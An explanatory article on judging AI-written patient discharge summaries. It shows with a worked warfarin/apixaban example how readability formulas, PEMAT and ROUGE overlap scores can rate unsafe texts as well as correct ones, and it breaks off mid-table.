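# Judging AI-written discharge summaries for patients: readability scores, overlap metrics and clinical safety

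## Discharge texts for patients and the ways of judging them

A discharge summary is the account of a hospital stay that clinicians write when a patient leaves. It gives the reason for admission, the diagnoses, the test results and treatment, and the plan for what comes next. Doctors write it mainly for other doctors, but since 2021 hospitals in the United States have had to let patients read it without delay. Research groups have been testing whether a large language model (a program such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that writes text in answer to instructions) can put it into plain language. The result is a patient-facing discharge text, meaning a summary, letter or set of instructions about a hospital stay written for the patient.

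Studies often evaluate such texts with automatic scores. A readability formula estimates reading difficulty from surface features such as word and sentence length, and usually gives the result as a grade level, meaning years of US schooling. An overlap score measures how closely the text matches one that a human wrote. Both take very little computation, but neither uses the patient's record, so a text can score well even if its instructions name the wrong drug.

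### The document and its readers

Much of the research uses discharge notes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which have sections for different readers. The Brief Hospital Course summarizes for clinicians what happened between admission and discharge. The Discharge Instructions, usually the last section, are written for the patient and cover medicines, diet, therapies and follow-up appointments. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition called "Discharge Me!" in which teams had to generate both sections. The competition used these two because doctors cannot readily copy them from earlier notes and have to write them from scratch.

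Other hospitals divide the material differently. At NYU Langone Health in New York, the discharge instructions are a separate document. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 therefore rewrote the discharge summaries to explain what had happened in hospital and left the next steps to the instructions. This division matters for safety because a mistake in the history misinforms the patient, while one in the instructions can change which tablets the patient takes.

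Drafting summaries for clinicians is a related task with its own literature. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026), for example, GPT-4 drafted the clinical summary and plan of action for patients of a London hospital group, and the intended readers were professionals. Results from these studies do not directly apply to summaries for patients, because a family doctor who reads that a patient should take two blood thinners at once will probably telephone the ward, but the patient probably won't.

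Discharge texts for patients could be much better. *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen et al., 2025) cites a study published in 2013 that interviewed patients after discharge. In that study, 59.6% of patients could accurately describe the diagnosis that had brought them to hospital, and 43.9% could fully describe their follow-up appointments.

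### Why patients now see the record

The legal change came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016 and which targets "information blocking". The federal government's page *Information Blocking* defines this as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or a listed exception covers it. The act applies to healthcare providers, developers of certified health software and the networks that carry records between them. A provider blocks information only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere, whereas a developer is also responsible for what it should have known.

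According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, the federal rule against information blocking has required hospitals since 5 April 2021 to offer patients eight types of clinical note free of charge, including discharge summaries (*Rule against Information Blocking Took Effect April 5, 2021*, 2021). Guides differ a little on how the notes must reach the patient. CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, states in *Cures Act* that they must be available immediately through a secure online portal. OpenNotes, a movement that promotes shared notes, states in *onc federal rule* that patients get rapid, free and full access on request, and that the right extends to test results, medication lists and referral information.

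US rules on health software and records are still changing. In October 2026 the federal health IT office cut 14 of its 60 criteria for certifying health software but put off decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). In November the health department issued a new rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, that sets a 15-day deadline for access to records (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026).

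The Cures Act requires hospitals to release discharge notes to patients but does not regulate their wording. Clinicians write these notes for one another in technical language full of abbreviations, and patients with limited health literacy struggle to understand them. *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (2025) starts from this problem, as does most other work on the subject.

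### Source record, prompt, output

The model generates its output from a source record, which is either the clinical notes or the finished discharge summary, and a prompt, the instruction on what to do with that record.

At NYU, physicians and an engineer refined prompts through hundreds of versions over six weeks in 2023. The prompts specified that the summary should suit a patient who reads at a sixth-grade level, and the one they chose included sample inputs and outputs for the model to imitate. They kept dates, the reason for admission, the hospital course, diagnoses and procedures in the patient's version, and left out the billing table and diagnostic studies. GPT-4 then wrote the summary in a one-page question-and-answer format.

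Choices like these partly determine the result before the model writes anything. GPT-4 could not include a test result that the team had already removed. Because the prompt was designed to produce sixth-grade text, a sixth-grade score mainly shows that the prompt worked.

Because a language model composes new sentences, it can make two kinds of error. An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, is one that has no basis in the source record. An omission is information in the source record that the patient needs but that is missing from the output. Some hospitals therefore add clinician sign-off, in which a clinician approves the draft, with or without edits, before the patient receives it.

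### MIMIC, the dataset behind many studies

Real discharge notes are confidential, and few researchers can get them directly from a hospital, so many use MIMIC, a database that Beth Israel Deaconess and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepare from the hospital's records. The current generation, MIMIC-IV, covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023). Its companion collection of notes, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports.

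Before MIMIC notes are released, software replaces each identifier listed in US privacy law, such as a name or location, with three underscores. In a patient's instructions, this removes the name of the doctor to see, and usually the appointment date and the phone number to call. A study on MIMIC can therefore show very little about whether a model gets these details right, though patients depend on them at home.

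MIMIC's notes also all come from one hospital. The collection contains no daily progress notes or nursing notes, so a model that works from its text lacks much of what the discharging doctor knew. Researchers also have to pair source records with patient texts themselves. Hegselmann and colleagues used the Brief Hospital Course as the source and treated the Discharge Instructions as a doctor's summary for the patient. After they filtered out poor examples, about 100,000 of the original notes remained. The "Discharge Me!" organisers drew 109,168 emergency admissions from the same collection.

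The terms of access to MIMIC influence which models appear in the results. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement not to share the data with third parties. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, strongly recommends in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) that researchers run models on their own machines. It accepts cloud services only if the provider does not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. This favours small open models. Several of the leading "Discharge Me!" teams used such models, including Meditron-7B, Meerkat-7B and BioBART, which are far weaker than the commercial models a hospital could buy in late 2026.

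### Three comparisons

What a score can detect depends on what it compares with what.

Readability formulas use only the output text. Zaretsky and colleagues computed their scores in Microsoft Word, without the patient's notes. Understandability ratings, in which people judge content, wording and layout with a checklist such as PEMAT (the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool), also assess only the output, although a human reader may notice things that a formula does not measure. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn that readability formulas measure form and that "a readable passage can still be wrong". They say researchers should report an accuracy measure alongside readability scores.

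Overlap scores compare the output with a human-written reference text. ROUGE counts shared words and word sequences, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can also raise the score. In practice, the reference is whatever a doctor wrote when the patient left, although studies often give it a label that suggests more authority. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered versions of Llama, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini, calls its references "gold-standard summaries", and Xu and colleagues call theirs the "ground truth". The "Discharge Me!" leaderboard averaged eight measures across both target sections, so a single number covered the text for clinicians and the text for patients.

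The remaining comparison is between the output and the source record. McKinney and colleagues describe tools that split a generated text into individual facts and check whether a passage in the source supports each one. These tools can find unsupported statements but not omissions, because a missing fact is not there to check. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the record, use clinical judgement to decide what this patient needs to know, and look for it in the output. The choice of source record also matters. The annotators who worked with Hegselmann and colleagues had only the Brief Hospital Course, so they marked a true statement as unsupported if the doctor had taken it from elsewhere in the chart.

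Some studies measure overlap, readability and factuality together. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026), on plain-language versions of radiology reports, gives the three equal weight. Overlap can favor a different model than the other measures do. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a test built on simulated conversations at discharge, Meta's LLaMA3.1-70B led on word overlap, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.34, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the highest ratings for factuality and completeness. A simulated patient who had read only GPT-5-mini's summary answered 83% of the comprehension questions correctly, the best result of any model. Language models played both the judge and the patient, so the result is weak evidence about real patients.

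### From a score to a claim about safety

Hardly anyone would call a grade level a proof of safety. The claim tends to arrive in steps, each of which sounds reasonable.

The readability inference assumes that a text with a low grade level is easy to read, that patients will therefore understand it correctly, and that this understanding will keep them safe. Xu and colleagues make part of this inference when they write that readability "directly relates to patient comprehension, engagement, and adherence to treatment plans". They also describe some of the generated instructions as more understandable than the doctors' own, based on two readability formulas, although no patient took part. Comprehension is what a reader can correctly report or explain after reading, so only readers can provide evidence of it. Even perfect comprehension protects patients only if the text is correct.

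A high overlap score against a reference shows that a generated text is safe only if the two texts have the same content and the reference is correct and complete. Texts that share most of their words may still differ on the point that matters, and the reference itself may be wrong or leave something out.

An invented case shows the weak points. A hospital has switched a patient from warfarin, an older blood thinner, to apixaban, a newer one. Taking both can cause dangerous bleeding, while taking neither leaves the patient at risk of the clots the treatment is meant to prevent. Version A is correct and also serves as the reference.

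| Version | Wording | Blood thinners the patient takes |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Stop taking warfarin. Take one apixaban tablet twice a day. Call us if you see blood in your urine." | Apixaban |
| B | "Keep taking warfarin. Take one apixaban tablet twice a day. Call us if you see blood in your urine." | Warfarin and apixaban |
| C | "Stop taking warfarin. Call us if you see blood in your urine." | None |
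| D | "You no longer need warfarin. Your new blood thinner is apixaban. Have one in the morning and one at night. Red urine means you should phone the ward." | Apixaban |

B differs from A by one short, common word, which has no meaningful effect on its readability score and very little on its overlap score, while D is safe but shares few words with A. A patient who understands B perfectly and can explain it back correctly will take both drugs.

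A reviewer can tell the four apart by checking them against the source record. According to the record, the hospital stopped warfarin, so a reviewer who checks B sentence by sentence finds the error in its first sentence. The same check finds no error in C, because both of its sentences are true. To find the fault in C, the reviewer has to start from the record, see that the hospital started apixaban, and notice that C never mentions it.

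## Readability formulas and how easy a text is to read

Anyone can score the four versions of the blood-thinner instruction for readability by hand in a few minutes, because the common formulas need only counts of sentences, words, syllables or letters. American educators and the US Navy devised several of these formulas for schoolbooks and training manuals, which explains much of how the scores behave on medical text.

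### Four formulas and their inputs

Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, developed his first readability formula for a doctoral dissertation in 1943. It combined sentence length, the number of prefixes and suffixes, and the number of references to people. According to Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Flesch based it on 376 school reading passages with eight questions each. He chose the weights so that the formula predicted the grade at which children answered at least 75% of the questions correctly. The children were in grades three to seven.

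Five years later Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, published the simpler equation now known as Flesch Reading Ease:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A high Flesch Reading Ease score means an easy text, and most texts score between 0 and 100. The formula uses word length as a rough substitute for word difficulty. Other formulas of the time checked each word against a list of familiar ones. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch recalls trying those formulas on reading matter for adults without success, then turning to word length.

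Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall kept the list. Their formula, also from 1948, treats a word as difficult unless it appears among about 3,000 that American fourth-graders reliably understood. Regular plurals and past tenses of listed words count as familiar. Readability Formulas' *The Original Dale-Chall Readability Formula* gives the weights:

Dale-Chall score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences), plus 3.6365 if more than 5% of the words are difficult

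A conversion table turns the score into a grade. A score up to 4.9 suits a fourth-grader, 5.0 to 5.9 means grades five and six, 6.0 to 6.9 means grades seven and eight, and so on up to 9.0 or more, which means college. The adjustment makes the score jump at its threshold. A 100-word text that averages ten words per sentence scores 1.3 with five difficult words and 5.1 with six, so a single unfamiliar word can move a text into a higher grade band.

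The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, from 1975, uses the same two inputs as Reading Ease but gives its answer in school grades:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula both use sentence length and word length, but they weight them differently. Relative to word length, sentence length counts nearly three times as much in the grade formula as in Reading Ease.

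In the same year Meri Coleman and T. L. Liau published an index for scoring by machine. Computers count letters more reliably than syllables, so the index uses letters:

Coleman-Liau grade = 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8

Flesch-Kincaid is the usual choice of readability formula, but there are many others, including SMOG, which relies on the number of words with three or more syllables in a sample of 30 sentences. *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024) reviewed 34 studies of legal and regulatory writing and found Flesch-Kincaid in more of them than any other measure. Nearly three-quarters of those studies dealt with informed-consent forms, so much of the "legal" writing they covered was meant for patients.

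### What a grade meant to the Navy

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade to match training manuals to the sailors who had to use them. In the autumn of 1974 they tested 531 enlisted personnel, most of them recent high-school graduates, in four technical schools. Each person took a standard reading test, which gave a reading grade, then read nine of 18 passages from Navy manuals and filled in the blanks where the researchers had deleted every fifth word.

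A passage counted as eighth-grade material if half of the people who read at eighth-grade level filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. Earlier research had equated a score of 35% with about 75% on a multiple-choice test. The team then fitted the weights so that sentence length and syllable count predicted these grades as well as possible.

A grade of six means that half of sixth-grade readers pass a moderate test on the text, not that sixth-graders in general will understand it. That may be a sensible standard for a manual used with an instructor at hand, but it is a strange one for a patient alone at home with a new anticoagulant.

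Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but their own figures show larger errors. The new Flesch formula came within one grade of the sailors' results on only five of the 18 passages used to derive it. It put the passage on saluting at grade 9.3, while the sailors' answers put it at 5.8. It put a passage on rope at 11.8, while their answers put it at 16.1.

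The Navy formulas also rated the same passages one to one and a half grades lower than the older formulas did. The team thought this was partly because sailors already knew the vocabulary of Navy documents. Few patients know the vocabulary of cardiology, so Flesch-Kincaid may well understate how hard a medical text is for them.

### The blood-thinner instruction, scored

Version A, the correct one, has 19 words, 3 sentences and 27 syllables. That averages 6.33 words per sentence and 1.42 syllables per word, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6.33 + 11.8 × 1.42 − 15.59, or 3.6. The other scores are calculated the same way. In the Dale-Chall column, "warfarin", "apixaban", "urine" and "ward" are counted as the words missing from the list.

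| Version | Words / sentences / syllables | Reading Ease (higher is easier) | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Coleman-Liau grade | Dale-Chall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 19 / 3 / 27 | 80.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| B: patient takes both drugs | 19 / 3 / 27 | 80.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| C: patient takes neither drug | 12 / 2 / 16 | 87.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| D: correct, reworded | 28 / 4 / 37 | 87.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

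B gets the same score as A on every formula, because "Keep" and "Stop" each have four letters and one syllable, and both are familiar words.

C scores better than A on three of the four formulas. It omits the sentence containing "apixaban", the longest word in the instruction at four syllables, and this lowers the averages. Leaving out this vital drug improves the Flesch-Kincaid grade by more than a year of schooling. The Dale-Chall score gets slightly worse because the missing sentence contained mostly familiar words.

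The formulas can also disagree about a good text such as D. It scores as easier than A on Flesch-Kincaid (2.7 against 3.6) but harder on Coleman-Liau (4.8 against 3.7), because words such as "longer", "thinner" and "should" have few syllables but many letters. Dale-Chall puts all four versions at grades seven to eight, about four grades above the Flesch-Kincaid result for A.

Drug names are long words that patients need. If the middle sentence of A read "Take one new pill twice a day", the Flesch-Kincaid grade would drop from 3.6 to 1.2, but a patient who came home with three new boxes could not tell from that sentence which pill to take twice a day.

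Abbreviations cause the opposite problem, making hard text score as easy. "You had AF. We did a TEE and a DCCV." describes an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation), an ultrasound probe in the gullet and an electric shock to restore the rhythm. Most patients would understand almost none of it. Its grade is −1.8, below the start of school, if a program counts each abbreviation as one syllable, and 5.2 if it counts the letters as people speak them. Both grades meet a sixth-grade target.

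### One text, several grades

A text's readability score also depends on the choice of calculator, sometimes more than on the wording. In *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022) scored ten health web pages with eight readability calculators and by hand. A page on risk factors for diabetes had a hand-scored Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.9, while the calculators gave it grades from 9.9 to 20.4. The widest gap in the study, 12.9 grades, was for the same page under another formula, the Automated Readability Index.

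The trouble lies largely in deciding where a sentence ends. Discharge texts are full of bulleted lists, decimal points and abbreviations such as "Dr.", and a program can miscount sentences because of any of them. Bulleted lists often have no full stops, so a program may count a whole list as one sentence. A list of ten medicines with four words on each line would then become a 40-word sentence, and a text made up of such lists would score 14 grades higher than if the program had counted each line separately. Decimal points and abbreviations can lower the score when a program counts them as the end of a sentence.

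After the researchers removed incomplete sentences and stray full stops, the calculators' scores were mostly within about two grades of one another. But they had to discard more than 20% of the text on half of the pages, and in a discharge document the discarded part could easily be the medication list. Microsoft Word's Flesch-Kincaid scores agreed well with hand scoring, which is reassuring about the NYU study, where the team used Word.

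Readability formulas can give the same text different grades even when the counting is consistent. *The readability and quality paradox* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about chest pain in children, and ChatGPT's answers averaged grade 11.8 on the Automated Readability Index and 14.7 on Coleman-Liau. A team that reports only one formula can therefore change its result by about three grade levels through its choice of formula, even unintentionally. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* (2026) sensibly advises treating absolute values as dependent on the tool and comparing texts only when the same tool scored them under the same settings. By that standard, a statement such as "our summaries are at a sixth-grade level" means little unless the paper names the formula and the program and explains how the program handled lists.

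### Do the scores agree with people?

Researchers often report Flesch-Kincaid as a measure of how easy people find a text. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, using 60 summaries of ten scientific papers, some written by experts and some by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. People had rated each summary for reading ease from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between these ratings and the scores from eight readability formulas, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together and 0 means no linear relationship.

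Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, so it accounts for less than 3% of their variation. Dale-Chall had the highest correlation of the formulas at 0.37, followed by Coleman-Liau at 0.36. Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same inputs as Flesch-Kincaid but weights them differently, had a correlation of 0.29. Flesch-Kincaid's heavier weight on sentence length is therefore probably part of why it does worse on this kind of text.

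The team also asked five open language models to rate the summaries on the same scale, and all of them beat every formula. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, did best at 0.56. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model that a hospital could run on its own machines, reached 0.52. Even the best result leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The researchers also caution that language models' ratings can be biased and are harder to interpret than a formula's scores.

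Flesch-Kincaid can misjudge how hard a text is to read. One summary dealt with a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, which it explained as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5, but Flesch-Kincaid put it at grade 13.9, college level, because the disease's name is long and the formula does not account for the explanation. A medical abstract about a bile acid called GCDC got an easier grade of 10.0, although Llama gave it the lowest possible rating. Flesch-Kincaid counts syllables, so it treats acronyms as short, easy words. Across ten collections of scientific summaries, it ranked the abstracts of computer-science papers second easiest, behind only summaries for children, while Llama ranked them hardest.

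Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers studying plain-language summaries stop using Flesch-Kincaid and report Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau alongside a language model's rating. They limit this recommendation to summaries of scientific articles and say it may not hold for clinical notes.

The formulas' failures with acronyms and explained terms surely occur in discharge texts too, since they follow from the arithmetic and would occur in any text with abbreviations or disease names. The exact correlations may not hold. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) used 180 summaries from the same source as Cachola and colleagues, which averaged 66 words in about two sentences. Averages over two sentences are unstable, while a discharge text usually runs to several hundred words.

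Belem and colleagues also tested the measures on four other sets of English texts, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that depends only on the order of the scores. Flesch-Kincaid's correlation with the difficulty labels was 0.15 for the scientific summaries, 0.58 for a set of explanations by people that ranged from elementary to graduate level, and between 0.36 and 0.40 for the other three sets. So the formula works better when the texts range from very easy to very hard.

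A readability formula will probably rank a clinician's discharge summary and a plain-language version of it correctly, because the two usually differ a lot in difficulty. But plain-language versions from two language models may be close in difficulty, and then a half-grade difference in their scores is almost no help to a hospital in judging which one patients would find easier.

Readability formulas miss some of the reasons people give for finding a text easy or difficult. Belem and colleagues sorted the explanations that raters gave for 90 judgements of difficulty. The most frequent reason was wording, which the formulas partly capture. Raters also mentioned the school level at which a subject is taught and the presence of examples or analogies, which they took as a sign that a text was easy. No formula in common use measures either. A count of difficult words did better on average than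 any of the well-known formulas, and three versions of a language-model judge did better still.

The evidence closest to patient information comes from *PlainMedScale* (Brocai, Papagno and Ohta, 2026), a collection of German and English medical articles at four levels of difficulty. The levels are a professional reference manual, the same publisher's consumer manual, a government health portal, and a plain-language source (a pharmacy magazine in German, the National Health Service website in English). Because the articles cover the same diseases, a good measure of difficulty should rise at every step from the plain-language source to the professional manual.

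Most of the measures failed this test. For the German texts, the share of nouns was higher in the plain-language magazine than on the government portal, when it should have been lower. One classic formula passed, the Wiener Sachtextformel (Vienna formula), which Richard Bamberger and Erich Vanecek developed for German non-fiction. Its average score was 6.8 for the plain-language magazine, 10.3 for the government portal, 10.8 for the consumer manual and 12.2 for the professional one. A measure of medical jargon also passed. No readers took part, so the four levels reflect the publishers' intentions, but the result shows that a suitable formula can rank medical texts by intended difficulty.

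Brocai and colleagues then had an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, rewrite articles from all four levels in plain language. On average, the rewrites were about as easy to read as the plain-language source, but those from harder sources stayed slightly harder. If discharge summaries behave the same way, patients with the most complicated stays would get the hardest texts, and an average grade over all patients would not show this.

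### Better scores on longer texts

In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) used three readability measures established for German, because Flesch-Kincaid does not suit the language's longer words. They were a German adaptation of Flesch Reading Ease; the Vienna formula, which gives a school grade between 4 and 15; and LIX, a Swedish measure that adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with more than six letters.

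The team collected 20 real cardiology discharge summaries from nine German hospitals. Doctors had written them for other doctors, and they averaged 268 words. In May 2024, GPT-4o rewrote each one for patients in two ways, once from a single prompt containing the whole summary and once by working through its four sections in turn (diagnoses, the account of the stay, medicines and recommendations). The table gives the medians, and the targets are the researchers' equivalents of a US sixth-grade level.

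| Measure | Original | GPT-4o, whole text | GPT-4o, by section | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Ease, German version (higher is easier) | 17.7 | 43.0 | 47.8 | about 63 |
| Vienna formula | 13.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 6 |
| LIX | 55.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 | about 38 |
| Length in words | 287 | 381.5 | 866 | none |

Every score improved, but none reached the target. By the Vienna formula, GPT-4o's texts were about as readable as the German government portal in the *PlainMedScale* comparison and much harder to read than the plain-language magazine, though the two studies used different software.

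The section-by-section versions had the best scores but were three times as long as the originals. The formulas don't account for total length because they use only averages. Version A of the blood-thinner instruction would still score 3.6 if it were pasted ten times in a row. A patient checking a dose has to find it among 866 words.

Some of the added text is useful. Plain language often needs material that the original leaves out, such as what a diagnosis means or why a test was necessary. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, call this background explanation and cite psychological experiments in which it improved understanding, especially for readers who knew little about the subject. But when a model adds background explanation, it writes statements that the source record does not contain, and somebody has to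 check them.

Rust and colleagues also had 12 doctors rate the texts, three per text. The doctors agreed that patients would understand the text in 88% of ratings for the whole-text versions and 97% for the section-by-section versions. They agreed that the text was correct in 85% and 80% of ratings, respectively. The longer texts did better on completeness, at 92% against 78%. None of these differences between the two prompts was statistically significant, and the sample was only 20 summaries. Still, in 12 of the 60 ratings of the texts with the best reading scores, the doctor did not agree that the text was correct. In their comments, doctors mentioned misleading information and insensitive wording.

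The figures on comprehensibility are doctors' guesses, since no patient rated the texts.

### Understandability and the PEMAT checklist

A text can have short words and sentences and still be confusing. The instructions may be in the wrong order, an important warning may be in the middle of a paragraph, or the purpose of the document may be unclear. PEMAT, the understandability checklist from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers these features.

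The version for printed materials has 24 items. Raters answer "agree" or "disatree" to each one, or mark some as not applicable. Seventeen items concern understandability, including whether the material makes its purpose evident, uses everyday language, defines medical terms, presents numbers clearly, avoids making readers do calculations, breaks information into short sections with informative headings, and puts it in a logical order. Several others cover pictures and tables. The remaining seven items concern actionability, meaning whether readers can tell what to do. For example, raters check whether the text names at least one action, addresses the reader directly and breaks an action into explicit steps.

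Each group of items has its own score, the percentage of applicable items that the rater marks "agree". If 13 understandability items apply to a discharge letter and the rater agrees with 11, the letter scores 85%. Many studies treat 70% as a pass.

PEMAT covers things that readability formulas miss. A rater would credit Version D of the blood-thinner instruction for explaining apixaban as "your new blood thinner", whereas Flesch-Kincaid only counts the extra syllables. A heading such as "Your medicines" helps the PEMAT score but has almost no effect on the grade level. The 866-word texts from GPT-4o might lose marks for information that distracts from their purpose, or gain them for clear sections. Human raters have to decide, and they do not always agree.

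However, the checklist does not cover accuracy. Version B names an action, addresses the reader directly and gives a clear dose schedule, so it would earn the same marks as A. Version C would lose few marks. Good results on both kinds of measure therefore do not establish that a summary is accurate. This limit applies to the NYU study, where GPT-4's versions improved on the originals in both grade level and PEMAT score.

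### How to lower a grade without helping the reader

Kincaid and colleagues recognized as early as 1975 that readability formulas have a weakness: a writer can satisfy them by simply cutting sentences in two. If a text is made up of 30-word sentences, splitting each into two of 15 words lowers its Flesch-Kincaid grade by almost six, even if the vocabulary stays the same.

Tanprasert and Kauchak showed that deliberately damaging a text can improve its readability score. They altered the output of five programs for simplifying news articles, the most recent from 2017. In one experiment they inserted a full stop at a random point in every sentence, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade of one leading program, Dress-Ls, fell from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.2, and another program's grade dropped below zero.

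Other automatic measures changed little. SARI, a simplification score that compares the output with both the original and human-written versions, went from 0.363 to 0.361 with the random full stops. BLEU, which counts word sequences that the output shares with a human-written version, fell from 0.237 to 0.195. With random full stops added to only one sentence in ten, Dress-Ls would have scored better than the other programs on all three measures. Reporting several scores therefore gives less protection against misleading results than it appears to.

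The same trick on version A produces "Stop taking. Warfarin. Take one apixaban. Tablet twice a day. Call us if you. See blood in your urine." The grade falls from 3.6 to 2.4.

Modern language models do not write like that, but discharge texts may have a less obvious version of the same problem, in which a score improves as a by-product of some other change. One program in the study, Hybrid, shortened the average sentence from 23 words to 12 without splitting any, which it could do only by deleting words, and its grade improved as a result. If a hospital team revises its prompt until the average reaches grade six, the model may have explained things in simple words, or it may have dropped the name of a drug, the reason for a test or a condition such as "unless your doctor tells you otherwise". The grade looks the same in each case. Brocai and colleagues point out that simplifying any text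 involves some omission, so readers cannot tell from length alone which has happened.

Tanprasert and Kauchak suggest that researchers report average sentence length, average syllables per word and the share of sentences the program split, instead of the grade. Adding total length would make sense for discharge texts, given what happened in the German study. These figures do not measure quality either, but they show what the model changed.

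### Where the formulas are useful

A short script can apply readability formulas to every discharge text that a hospital produces in a day, which no panel of raters could do. The formulas are also repeatable. In the study of varicose veins, running each text through the calculator three times gave identical results, whereas a human rater's scores can vary from day to day and a language model's may change after an update. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (2026) describes scoring chatbot answers with a script and checking a tenth of them by hand. The automatic counts of words and sentences were within 2% of the manual ones.

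Readability formulas can flag dense text. The original German summaries had a median Reading Ease of 17.7 out of 100, low enough to conclude without a validation study that most patients would struggle with them. Difficult instructions can lead to mistakes. Kincaid and colleagues cite an Air Force study that traced many costly errors to hard-to-read manuals, with more errors where the text was more difficult.

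A high grade is more informative than a low one. A letter that scores at grade 14 probably has long sentences or a lot of technical vocabulary, and someone should look at it. If the cause is only a medication list without full stops or a disease name that the letter explains well, the check takes a nurse about a minute. A letter that scores at grade five may be clear, but it may also be full of abbreviations or leave out a drug. Hospitals that use a formula as a filter should therefore send high-scoring letters back for rewriting and still review the low-scoring ones.

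DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, describes a good use of a readability formula. Researchers applied SMOG to 107 sets of instructions for fitting child car seats and found that they were written, on average, at a tenth-grade level, too hard for 80% of adult readers in the United States. That was a good reason for manufacturers to rewrite them. The study did not assess whether the instructions were complete or well organised, and a parent could follow a sixth-grade version exactly and still fit the seat wrongly if it left out a strap.

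## Overlap scores and how close a text is to a reference

Leaving out a vital drug can improve a text's readability score, but it can lower the overlap score, because the doctor's text used as the reference has medical content. Overlap scores come from fields such as machine translation, where a good output tends to resemble a good human version. That assumption fits plain-language discharge texts less well, because the model's job is to replace the doctor's words.

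### ROUGE and shared words

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of measures for summaries. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced four of them. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and gives three numbers:

ROUGE-1 precision = shared words ÷ words in the generated text

ROUGE-1 recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

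Recall is low when the generated text leaves out much of the reference, and precision is low when the generated text adds words that the reference lacks. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one.

The reference here is version A of the blood-thinner instruction, the correct one, which has 19 words. Version C, which omits apixaban, has 12 words, and all of them occur in A. Its precision is therefore 12 ÷ 12, or 1, its recall is 12 ÷ 19, or 0.63, and its F1 is 0.77. Version D, the safe paraphrase, has 28 words but shares only eight with A: "you", "warfarin", "your", "blood", "apixaban", "one", "in" and "urine". ("You" and "one" occur twice in D but once in A, so each counts once.) Its F1 is 0.34.

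ROUGE-L accounts for word order, which ROUGE-1 ignores. It uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text to get precision and recall. Lin illustrated the difference on slides for a 2004 workshop with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words, so both score 0.75 on ROUGE-1. On ROUGE-L, the first sentence, which has the right meaning, still scores 0.75, but the second scores 0.5 because its longest match is "the gunman".

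The table adds version E, which swaps the two drug names: "Stop taking apixaban. Take one warfarin tablet twice a day. Call us if you see blood in your urine."

| Version, scored against A | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
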